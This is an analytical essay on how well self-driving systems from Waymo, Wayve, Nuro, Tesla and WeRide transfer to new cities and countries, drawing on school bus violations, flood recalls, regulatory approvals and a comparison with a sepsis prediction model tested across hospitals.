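Two of Waymo's most serious known failures came to light in cities where it had only recently begun service. In Atlanta and Austin, its cars drove past stopped school buses, and in San Antonio one drove into a flood. Each failure led Waymo to recall all its driverless cars, but neither showed up much in the crash rates. Judging how well the system transfers to new cities depends on whether those cities caused the failures or exposed weaknesses the cars had everywhere.

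### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

When a school bus flashes its red lights and extends the small stop sign on its side, other drivers must wait until the signals are off. On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing close to students who were getting off. A local television station aired video of the incident that month (Michigan Public, 2025). Waymo told ConsumerAffairs that the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle (*How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*).

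NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. It considered earlier cases very likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. Austin's school district soon found some after the Atlanta case prompted it to search video from its own bus cameras, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) reports that by November 20 the district had counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, the car drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

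Waymo traced the problem to its August 20 software release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Its cars already had a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions, so the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Waymo installed a fix between November 5 and 17, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which links 12 citations and no collisions to the fault.

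Five of the 19 illegal school bus passes in Austin happened after November 5, when Waymo assured the school district that the updates were in place. They don't prove that the fix failed, because some cars had not yet received it. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., and Waymo declined. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked whether the company would file a recall. Waymo announced one on December 5 and said its cars now did better around school buses than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, but it did not change how they drove because they all already had the new software.

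Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally. In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses for a four-hour test with two cars. The district's transportation director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed the test (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). By mid-January, the total had reached 24.

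The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has examined one of the later cases. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo on a wide Austin street was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on the opposite side. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that five other vehicles also passed the bus. These findings, from March 2026, are preliminary and give no probable cause. The investigation was still open in November.

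On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), and Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

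The fix did not end the problem, but it may have made it less frequent. NHTSA's count covers a much longer period after the fix than before it. In Austin, the total rose by five between November 20 and mid-January, roughly five school weeks excluding the holidays. The earlier rate would have added seven or eight. A difference that small could be chance, so it isn't possible to tell from Austin's figures whether the fix helped.

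### Did the cars do worse there, or did someone look?

The number of passes a city documents depends on three things:

$$N = E \times p \times d$$

The number of recorded violations depends on how many stopped school buses the cars meet, how likely a car is to pass one illegally, and how likely someone is to record it. Only a higher chance of passing illegally in Austin and Atlanta would mean that the system had transferred badly.

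Cities differ in how well they detect these failures. Austin has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024. Its bus drivers had reported none of the Waymo passes, so the district would have had nothing to report without the footage.

This matters for interpreting Los Angeles, where Waymo had been driving for longer. The school district there told Blad (2026), for *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, that it had no documented incidents. But California doesn't let districts use stop-arm cameras to cite drivers, according to School Bus Fleet, so Los Angeles has less reason to collect such footage. Suppose Waymo's cars had passed 50 buses there illegally and someone had reported one pass in a hundred. The expected number of reports would be 0.5, and the chance of receiving none would be

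$$e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$$

If the cars had made no illegal passes, the chance of receiving no reports would be 1. That is only 1.6 times the chance if they had made 50, so the lack of reports is very weak evidence that they made none rather than 50.

Differences in state law also complicate the comparison. California drivers need not stop for a school bus across a divided highway, and Blad notes that states also differ on four-lane roads, so the same maneuver can be legal in one city and a violation in another. This could also raise *p* in a new city if a driving policy trained mostly on California's streets learned California's rules. The bus in the NTSB case was across a road with two through lanes in each direction, where state laws differ. However, the car stopped for the bus and requested help, so it had not simply applied the wrong state's rule.

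Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars meet school buses in each city, though its chief safety officer said in January that they did so thousands of times a week across the country. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Philip Koopman puts the Austin fleet at about 200 cars, roughly one in 15 of those recalled. If cars elsewhere met buses as often and behaved the same way, Austin's 1.5 illegal passes a week would imply about 23 a week nationwide, nearly all of them unrecorded. This is a guess, but it shows how many violations could go unnoticed in cities without cameras.

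The August software release could explain only some of the failures, and it went to the whole fleet, so that explanation has nothing to do with place. Atlanta's schools counted nine violations from May 2025 to late January 2026, and Austin's count began in August, so both periods started before the release was in wide use. Koopman, who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, says that many of the videos show cars that never visibly slowed, whereas Waymo's explanation concerns cars that yielded and then moved again. The January 12 pass involved a remote agent's mistake. The cars evidently had more than one problem with school buses, and one software change could not have fixed them all.

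Most likely, the weakness existed across the fleet and Austin's cameras made it visible there, though *p* could still have been higher in the new cities. Waymo could probably settle the question, because it was tracking these events. According to its recall filing, engineers had analyzed "increased rates" of them in October 2025. Austin's footage from spring 2025 could also help. If it contained few Waymo passes, that would suggest the software was the cause, since the cars were already driving the same streets.

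More evidence may come from the cities that opened in 2026. Florida, Tennessee, Colorado and Nevada all allow camera enforcement, according to BusPatrol's *School Bus Safety Laws*. If a school district there has cameras on its buses and finds no Waymos passing them illegally, that would be much better evidence than Los Angeles provides. California may also change its rules. LegiPlex's *California Assembly Bill AB2449* (2026) describes a bill introduced in February 2026 that would create a stop-arm enforcement system with fines starting at $250.

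### The San Antonio flood

Floods stopped two empty Waymo cars in San Antonio in April 2026, two months after the company began carrying riders there. One became stranded early in the month, and on April 20 floodwater swept the other into Salado Creek, as Navarro and Clayton (2026) recount in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*.

In the second case, the software had detected the water. The car slowed down but did not stop on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The sensors and the software that interprets their data had therefore done at least part of their job on an unfamiliar street, and the mistake was in deciding what to do next.

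Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, including both older cars and the new generation. The recall covers systems dating back to March 17, 2022, around the time Waymo started driverless trips in San Francisco. The company thus treated the weakness as common to all its driverless cars, not as a gap in its knowledge of San Antonio. The school bus recall, by contrast, covered software less than three months old. A flaw can remain through four years and well over 100 million driverless miles if the cars rarely encounter what triggers it.

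Local preparation could still have helped. A map can mark roads that tend to flood, and Waymo changed its maps after the accident. But months of test driving before a launch may not include a flash flood.

On the day of the accident, Waymo restricted driving when and where faster roads were at high risk of flooding. Transport Topics' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* (2026) reports that the company was also working on a final remedy. NHTSA was still waiting for Waymo to describe one on May 11, according to the agency's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

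The restriction failed within weeks. On May 20 an empty Waymo drove into a flooded street in Atlanta and got stuck for about an hour. According to Carscoops, Waymo had been relying on National Weather Service alerts and said the rain fell so fast that the car was stuck before any alert went out. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026) reports that at least one other Waymo got into trouble in that storm.

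The next day Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. Service in San Antonio was already paused, as Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* notes. The company soon suspended service in Nashville too, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*. The long pause in San Antonio may partly explain why service there opened to everyone so much later than in Orlando.

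Waymo's software had trouble with floods not only in these six cities, which were all fairly new to the company, but also in San Francisco, one of the places where Waymo had the most experience. During a storm on November 18, 2026, several cars got stuck on flooded streets there and blocked traffic, as Campbell (2026) describes in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), but it still had to suspend service across the Bay Area at around 11 a.m. Five days later it announced another pause there ahead of the storms forecast for Thanksgiving, as ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports.

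Waymo either had no final repair for the flooding fault by then or did not trust the repair enough to keep the cars running through a storm. But the April recall concerned faster roads, so a successful repair might not have helped on San Francisco's city streets.

### A power cut in a familiar city

A rare event had also caused trouble earlier in San Francisco, a city Waymo knew well. On December 20, 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of the city and put out its traffic signals. Waymo's cars correctly treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent a remote agent a request for confirmation before proceeding. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

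A backlog of requests can build quickly. Suppose 70 agents each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If the cars send 170 requests a minute, the backlog grows by 30 every minute. After half an hour, 900 cars are waiting, and a new request takes more than six minutes to reach an agent. A system that works well at 130 requests a minute can stop working at 170, even though no car is driving any worse.

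Some of the stopped robotaxis also blocked one another. Stanford CIS notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and remote staff treat each car separately. Waymo eventually paused the service and returned its cars to their depots in waves. Koopman told Insurance Journal (*Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

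The trouble came from many cars needing help at once, so knowing the streets made no difference. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests early on, as a precaution, and that they had worked in smaller outages. A fleet large enough to overwhelm its remote staff is more likely in an established city than in one where service has just begun, so in this respect a new city may even be an easier place to operate.

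The outage and the November storm show that the system can fail in a rare situation even in a familiar place. In San Antonio, the cars faced a rare situation in a new place, so we can't tell which of the two mattered, although their later trouble in San Francisco suggests that it was the water. The best evidence of poor transfer would be an everyday situation that the cars handle well in Phoenix and badly in a new city. School buses are common enough to qualify, but nobody has published how the cars behave around them in Phoenix.

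### Repairs and restrictions

After a failure, a company can repair the software or restrict where and when the cars drive. In the earlier notation for the crash rate, *R*(*c*, *v*, *p*), a repair replaces the software version *v*, while a restriction tightens the operating limits, which are part of *p*.

A repair that works extends the system's competence. Waymo responded to the power cut with a fleet-wide software update that gives the cars information about regional outages, so they can cross dark intersections more decisively. If the update works, it will help in Tampa as much as in San Francisco, including during outages that nobody predicted.

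A restriction narrows the claim from "the cars can drive in Atlanta" to "the cars can drive in Atlanta when no flood is likely". This may be the responsible choice, and Waymo could make it within hours of the San Antonio accident. But the cars are no better at judging water, and their safety now depends on someone predicting the flood in time. In Atlanta, the water arrived before the alert.

Restrictions can also improve a crash rate without improving the driving. Suppose a fleet has 0.6 injury crashes per million miles in ordinary weather and 6 per million in severe storms, and drives 1% of its miles in storms. Its overall rate is

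$$0.99 \times 0.6 + 0.01 \times 6 = 0.654$$

If the company parks the cars during storms, the rate falls to 0.6. That is an 8% improvement with exactly the same software.

Companies often restrict service and update the software as well. In May 2026 Waymo suspended freeway rides nationwide while it worked on software for construction zones and flooded roads (Tolomia, 2026, *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*). A separate recall concerned cars that might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. NHTSA listed the restriction on freeway driving as an interim measure, with a software update to follow. Waymo returned to the freeways in July and left them again in November, so an assessment of its competence there would have changed between June and September, and again by December.

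Waymo tried to fix how its cars responded to school buses but refused to restrict their operation. Koopman argues that it should have treated stopped school buses as outside the cars' operating limits until it could prove the fix worked. He suggests that the cars could have avoided known bus stops at the scheduled times, or treated every stopped school bus as if it were loading children. Those measures would have disrupted service much less than the school district's request, which would have taken the cars off Austin's streets for more than eight hours every school day.

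Koopman's argument looks stronger in hindsight because the passes continued after the repair. A company can confirm immediately that its cars are staying away from bus stops, but it needs many encounters to confirm that they now behave correctly there. Until then, children bear the risk that the repair has failed.

### How can the crash rate stay low?

Passing a stopped school bus is dangerous because a child may step out from behind it, but usually no child does. Even if one illegal pass in a hundred injured someone, which would be an appalling rate, Austin's 24 passes would have caused 0.24 injury crashes on average. Waymo's cars had about 11 injury crashes of all kinds in Austin through June 2026, so the passes would have added about 2% to the total, too little for any statistical test to detect.

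For the same reason, the absence of collisions is poor evidence that the passes were safe. Austin and Atlanta had documented 33 passes by late January. If each had carried a 5% chance of hitting someone, there would still have been an 18% chance of no collisions at all:

$$0.95^{33} \approx 0.18$$

The cars can also break a traffic rule, such as stopping for a school bus, while their collision avoidance works normally and keeps the crash rate low. In its recall filing, Waymo stressed that the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians as they passed the buses. A January 2026 crash in Santa Monica, part of the Los Angeles area where Waymo had driven for years, shows how quickly the cars can brake. A child ran out from behind a double-parked car near an elementary school. By Waymo's account, its car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting her, and she had minor injuries.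 Waymo's own model predicted that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14.

Waymo says that its cars do better around school buses than people, who make an estimated 42 million illegal passes a year nationwide, but the Austin figures don't support this claim for the months in question. Koopman calculates that Waymo's cars there had 12 violations per 100 vehicles, while human drivers had about one per 100 residents. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the taxis drive perhaps six times as far as a private car. As a rough estimate, adjusting for distance leaves Waymo's rate at about twice the human rate, or four times if the human figure covers a full year instead of one semester. Waymo's cars were, however, far below the human benchmark for injury crashes in the same city.

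Koopman also objects to using old miles as evidence about new software. Waymo had driven 100 million driverless miles by July 2025, a month before it released the version with the school bus fault, so those miles could not have revealed the fault. The overall injury rate has stayed low through many software releases, so past miles do help predict the next version's average performance. They are much less useful for predicting its behavior in any one situation, so a company that changes its software every few weeks has to check each important situation again.

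## What happens when a driving system moves to another country?

Much of the driving task stayed the same across Waymo's American launches. From Phoenix to Tampa, traffic keeps right, stop signs are red octagons, and left turns cross oncoming traffic. All of this can change at once in another country.

In Tokyo, traffic keeps left, right turns cross oncoming traffic, and stop signs are red triangles. Claims Journal's *Nuro's Self-Driving Car Tech Hits Tokyo Streets in First International Deployment* (2026) also mentions dense streets and unfamiliar lane markings and signals. Priority rules vary too, and in much of continental Europe, drivers at a junction without signs usually have to let vehicles from the right go first, even if they arrive later. The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (2026) describes a medieval maze full of cyclists and jaywalking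 pedestrians, and jaywalking is generally legal in Britain.

Developers can imitate some of these changes easily. Mirroring an American recording turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic. But it also reverses the lettering on signs, and it doesn't change the American behavior of the people in the recording.

The research model whose planning error roughly doubled between Boston and Singapore planned paths only on recorded drives. Several companies have now tried taking their driving systems to another country in real cars.

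| System and place | Local driving data | Human at the wheel | Source of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayve, United States | 500 hours | Yes | Company |
| Wayve, Germany | None for the first test | Yes | Company |
| Wayve, Japan | 1% to 2% of training data | Yes | Company |
| Nuro, Tokyo | None in training, according to Nuro | Yes | Company |
| Waymo, Tokyo | Collected since April 2025 | Yes, with driverless service planned for 2027 | Company |
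| Tesla, European Union | 1.8 million km of test driving | Yes | Company and Dutch regulator |
| WeRide, Abu Dhabi | Collected since 2021 | No, since November 2025 | Company |

### How much local data did Wayve need?

Wayve has given the most detailed figures. It developed its model in Britain and first tried it in the United States without training it to drive on the right. According to EV Magazine, performance improved fivefold after the first 100 hours of American data and 40-fold after a further 400 hours. Wayve collected all 500 hours in eight weeks.

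The magazine doesn't define performance. If it means the distance driven between failures, the figures imply the following.

| Hours of American data | Performance | Failures per mile, compared with the first test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 100 | 5 | 20% |
| 500 | 40 | 2.5% |

The first 100 hours removed 80% of the failures, and the next 400 removed another 17.5%. The curve is therefore steep at first and then flattens, although the later hours still did a lot of good, since they removed seven-eighths of the failures that remained. (The 40-fold figure could also mean an improvement over the 100-hour model, which would make the total 200-fold.)

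A curve like this is what one would expect if some national differences are common and others rare. Every American drive includes traffic on the right, so the model gets thousands of examples within a few hours. Suppose another situation comes up once in 200 hours of driving. The chance that it appears at least once in *t* hours of data is

$$1 - e^{-t/200}$$

If a situation comes up once in 200 hours of driving, 100 hours of data have a 39% chance of including at least one example, and 500 hours have a 92% chance. If it comes up once in 10,000 hours, even 500 hours of data have only a 5% chance. A driverless car has to handle such a situation without a safety driver to step in. Wayve's curve stops well before it could show how much local data a driverless service needs.

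The model did badly in the United States at first. EV Magazine reports that 500 hours brought it to a level comparable with Britain, while Autonomous Vehicle International more cautiously says it was "approaching" that level. If getting there took a 40-fold improvement, the model initially performed about 40 times worse in the United States than at home. At that ratio, a car that went 400 miles between failures in London would have gone 10 in San Francisco. This weakens the zero-shot claim but supports the preparation claim, because eight weeks of data collection closed most of the gap.

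Wayve reported that a model trained on British and American data, but no German data, did three times as well in Germany as the first model had done in the United States. On the same scale, that is only about a thirteenth of the level reached after 500 hours of American data. The model had already learned to drive on the right, so the move to Germany was a smaller change than the first model's move to the United States. The result fits the academic evidence that training in more places helps in a new one, but Wayve still went on to collect German data.

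### Japan and the 90-city tour

EVMagz reports that Wayve doubled performance in Japan within a month, with local data making up only 1% of the total. That percentage is hard to compare with the 500 hours Wayve used in the United States without knowing the size of the whole dataset. If the dataset held 100,000 hours, 1% would be 1,000 hours, twice the American figure.

Within three months Wayve had a model for all its markets, with 2% Japanese data. By the company's figures, performance in Japan rose by as much as 275%. The gains were smaller in its older markets, at up to 210% on American roads, 190% on German ones and 150% on British ones. The last three figures are useful for separating better software from local training, which launch records can't do. A gain of 275% means that performance rose to 3.75 times its earlier level, while in the other countries it rose to between 2.5 and 3.1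 times. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{3.75}{3.1} \approx 1.2 \qquad\text{to}\qquad \frac{3.75}{2.5} = 1.5$$

Most of the improvement in Japan also appeared in countries where Wayve already drove, and only a factor of 1.2 to 1.5 was specific to Japan. This estimate is rough because the Japanese data may have helped elsewhere too.

Wayve's tour of 90 cities is closer to a zero-shot test. Wayve says 62% of the cities were new to its test fleet, though only about 13 were also absent from its data. The tour took more than 10,000 hours of driving, about 110 per city, all with a human supervising. Even if the supervisor had taken over once an hour, or more than 10,000 times in total, Wayve could still have truthfully said that one model drove in 90 cities. The number of takeovers per city would be much better evidence than the number of cities.

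The later tour of more than 500 cities doesn't settle whether the system can handle a new country either. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan says Wayve's model learned from data from over 70 countries, so the model may already have been familiar with a country's signs and rules when it reached a new city there.

Wayve doesn't yet run a driverless service, even in Britain. In September 2026, it and Uber opened what Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) calls London's first self-driving taxi service. The cabs still have a human in the driver's seat, as CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* reports, although Herbert (2026) described them as driverless in *Driverless robotaxis hit the streets of London*. Wayve plans to expand with Uber to Tokyo and ten other cities. Its results abroad so far show that supervised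 driving can transfer to other countries, but matching its British performance there would not by itself make the system ready to drive without a human.

### Did Nuro's system reach Tokyo without Japanese data?

Nuro's *One Model, All Roads* (2026) made the most direct zero-shot claim, announcing on March 11 that the company's cars were driving in Tokyo. Claims Journal reports that safety operators were on board and that Nuro said it had not trained the system on any Japanese driving data. Nuro said this was possible because the system learns the underlying structure of safe driving instead of memorizing each city's rules.

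But Nuro had also been collecting data in Japan. *Going Global* presents a data collection campaign there as a way to improve Nuro's model and says the company would combine the recordings with its other training data. Another Nuro page describes the campaign as "training on left-hand traffic".

Both accounts can be true. Nuro may have left the Japanese recordings out of training for the version it tested in Tokyo, perhaps to use them for evaluation. That would be a sensible design, and it would make the test zero-shot in the usual sense. But local data could still have influenced the result. If engineers tried ten versions of the model on the Japanese recordings and sent the best one to Tokyo, they would have used Japanese data to choose it. Nuro could clear this up by saying how it used the recordings.

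Even if Nuro's system worked as well in Tokyo as in California, it would still be a long way from driverless service. Its test cars in California averaged 646 miles per disengagement in the last year of state reports, so at the same rate in Tokyo a human would have to take over every few hundred miles. To judge how well the system transfers, one would need to compare its takeover rate in Tokyo with its rate on similar streets in an American city, with the same software and the same instructions to the safety drivers.

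### Waymo's preparation in Tokyo and London

Waymo does not claim that its software can drive in Tokyo without first training on data from the city. It is working there with Nihon Kotsu, a taxi company, and GO, a ride-hailing app. According to a partner's statement published by Waymo, Nihon Kotsu's drivers have been operating the cars since April 2025 to provide "the driving data necessary to adapt the Waymo Driver" to the city. That wording is stronger than Waymo's own for most American cities, where it says it refines the software "as needed".

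The three companies plan to open a driverless service in Tokyo in 2027 and expand it to about 100 cars, according to *Waymo宣布拟2027年在东京落地无人驾驶网约车服务* (青山, 2026). The date depends on approval from national and local regulators and on further validation. Testing has covered seven of Tokyo's wards, always with a Nihon Kotsu safety operator in the car.

Even if the Tokyo service opens on the first day of 2027, nearly 21 months will have passed since the first drives there. Waymo went from announcing Nashville to opening it to everyone in nine months. Some of the difference presumably comes from Japanese regulation and negotiations with partners, so it doesn't measure how much harder Tokyo is to learn. But it is evidence against the idea that launches simply keep getting faster, because moving to another country can slow them down again.

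The move to Tokyo will also involve a new vehicle, as the move to Las Vegas did. Jiji Press' *Toyota, Waymo to Start Driverless Taxi Operations in Japan* (2026) reports that Toyota will fit Waymo's system to its bZ4X electric car for the Japanese service, and that it also plans to market the vehicles in Britain.

In October 2025, Waymo said it would offer driverless rides in London in 2026. A year later, it still carried public riders only in the United States, in 15 cities.

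### What did European regulators find about Tesla?

The best outside evidence comes from Tesla's move to Europe, but it concerns driver assistance. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on April 10, 2026, the first such approval in Europe. It did so under a UN regulation for driver assistance (Electrek, *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands*, 2026). Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but remain responsible and must be ready to take over at once.

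European law requires approval before a company can sell a system like Tesla's FSD Supervised, whereas American carmakers certify their own vehicles. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, so had 18 months to test the system. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the agency did more than 1,000 test runs over more than 3,000 hours, on test tracks and public roads. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometers of European driving with the system on, and compared the test cars with recent Teslas that didn't have it.

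That distance is about 1.1 million miles. Human drivers would have about four injury crashes over that many miles at the benchmark rate Waymo uses for its five American areas, which is too few for a precise comparison. If professional test drivers supervised the cars, their care would also have improved the result.

RDW called the system safer than other driver assistance systems when it announced the approval, and "at least as safe" in June. Both times it attributed this to strict driver monitoring. Its conclusion is therefore mainly about the human and the software working together, and does not establish that Tesla's driving policy transfers to Dutch streets.

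By June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometers with no "relevant incidents", a term the Dutch regulator, RDW, doesn't define. RDW denied critics' claims that Tesla had given regulators misleading safety data, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026). The agency says it independently checked the data and Tesla's statistics, and it has made Tesla report monthly instead of yearly. But it keeps commercially sensitive information confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

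RDW also warns that the European and American versions of the software are not comparable. Tesla's American record is therefore poor evidence of how well the European version drives, and a good record in the Netherlands would not show that the American version could have driven there unchanged.

### Speeding, darkness and a new name

Other European authorities could accept the Dutch approval or wait for a vote of all EU member states. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, said in June that it was assessing the system's safety "particularly in Finnish conditions". Euronext's *Finland may approve Tesla's supervised self-driving software* reports that the assessment included how quickly drivers could retake control and how the system overtook when visibility was low. Checking this locally is sensible because Finland has long, dark roads, and a test in Amsterdam might not show how the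 system handles them.

The main dispute, though, was about speeding. Tesla's software let a driver set a speed up to 50% above the legal limit, such as 75 kilometers per hour in a 50 zone. *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that a Swedish transport authority recommended voting against the system for this reason. In November, RDW approved Tesla's request to lower the maximum to 10%, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). The setting now also returns to zero whenever the car starts (IT之家, *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整*, 2026). The German government had made the lower maximum and a new name conditions for its support, and the system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe.

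Two weeks later, RDW approved a further condition requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel above 130 kilometers per hour, according to San Vicente's *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD* (2026).

These changes altered what Tesla let drivers use the software to do and how closely drivers had to supervise it. None of them required the software to get better at driving. A company can therefore fail to meet a country's requirements even if its driving policy transfers perfectly, because how much speeding to allow is partly a product decision.

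*Finland approves Tesla driver assistance system* (Vimal, 2026) reports that ten EU countries had approved the system by early November, and that Finland followed on the basis of the Dutch approval. EU-wide approval needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group that has criticized the speed setting, says in its *Q&A* (2026) that the vote may take place on December 15.

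Tesla had earlier faced a different obstacle in China. Musk told investors in January 2025 that Chinese rules kept the company from sending training video abroad, while American rules kept it from training the system in China. Tesla instead used public internet videos of Chinese streets, which are still local data, though an unusually limited form of it. Musk named bus lanes, whose permitted hours vary, as a particular difficulty. The next month, Tesla released driver assistance for city streets in China, with the driver still responsible. In April 2025 the Chinese industry ministry told carmakers not to advertise driver assistance as self-driving, much as European regulators later objected to Tesla's name for its system.

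### Has any system gone driverless abroad without local preparation?

Chinese companies have gone furthest in running driverless cars outside their home country. WeRide's taxis began carrying passengers in Abu Dhabi in 2021 with a safety operator aboard. In November 2025, WeRide and Uber started commercial rides there with nobody at the wheel. Baidu and Pony.ai agreed in 2025 to bring their taxis to Dubai, and Baidu has been looking for opportunities to operate in Europe.

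WeRide developed its system mostly in China and reached driverless service in Abu Dhabi, which is good evidence for the preparation claim. But WeRide had about four years to prepare, and the move was easier than one from Arizona to Japan, because people drive on the right in both China and the United Arab Emirates, and Abu Dhabi has wide modern roads and very little rain.

None of these systems began driverless service in a new country zero-shot, that is, without training on local data. WeRide removed the human after years of local driving, and Waymo plans to do the same in Tokyo after almost two years of driving there. Wayve's tour and perhaps Nuro's test included driving without local training data, but a human was ready to correct the system.

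A human driver may be in the car because regulations require one, even if the software doesn't need one. Tesla's European approval covers only driver assistance, so the company would have to keep a responsible driver in the car however well the software drove. Still, Wayve's first American test suggests that caution is justified. It is the only one of these moves with published estimates of both the initial drop in performance and the recovery, and the drop was large enough that no company would have removed the driver.

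## What does the driving record imply for claims about other AI systems?

Waymo has kept its injury crash rate far below that of human drivers in all five areas where it publishes figures, always after months of local preparation. No company has yet run its cars without a human driver in a place it had not prepared for. Developers in other fields also say their systems work in any hospital, codebase or home, and it is often just as unclear whether they mean with or without preparation for each one.

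The driving record covers one field and a handful of companies, so it can't show that the same pattern holds in other fields. It does show which kind of claim has held up so far. Outsiders could check the claims because they had a separate failure rate for each place, a count of the miles driven, and a definition of failure that the company did not write.

The driving record is too small and varied to support a fixed discount on AI developers' claims. If the main forecasts of two out of four driving companies had come true, the 95% interval for the share of all developers whose forecasts come true would run from 7% to 93%, even assuming the four were a random sample of AI developers. Within driving, an average would also have misjudged both Waymo, which met most of its forecasts for named cities, and Tesla, which missed its 2025 forecasts by a wide margin.

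### What is the counterpart of a new city?

A fair test needs a place that the system's training data did not include. What counts as a place depends on the system.

| System | Counterpart of a new city | Typical local preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Medical prediction model | A hospital | Retraining on the hospital's records, choosing when to raise an alert |
| Coding agent | A codebase | Written instructions, automated tests, access to the team's tools |
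| Language model | A language | Extra text in that language, review by native speakers |
| Household robot | A home | Recordings of people guiding the robot there |

A new language is perhaps more like a new country, since grammar, script and customs can all change at once. The best evidence comes from hospitals, because researchers have tested one widely sold model in many places and published the results.

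### One sepsis model in many hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of medical records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version used the same coefficients at every hospital. Hundreds of hospitals therefore relied on the equivalent of a zero-shot claim, that the model would work without being adjusted to their own patients.

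Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. When Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model at the University of Michigan in 2021, they found 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. Outside tests of the first version have produced AUROCs from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

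In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model that each hospital can retrain on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it over 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, all of which had retrained it before switching it on.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
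|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

This version did about as well at Michigan as Epic had reported (0.83 to 0.86), and better at Emory and MetroHealth. The claim about preparation held up, as it has for Waymo. The first version, running in the background on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

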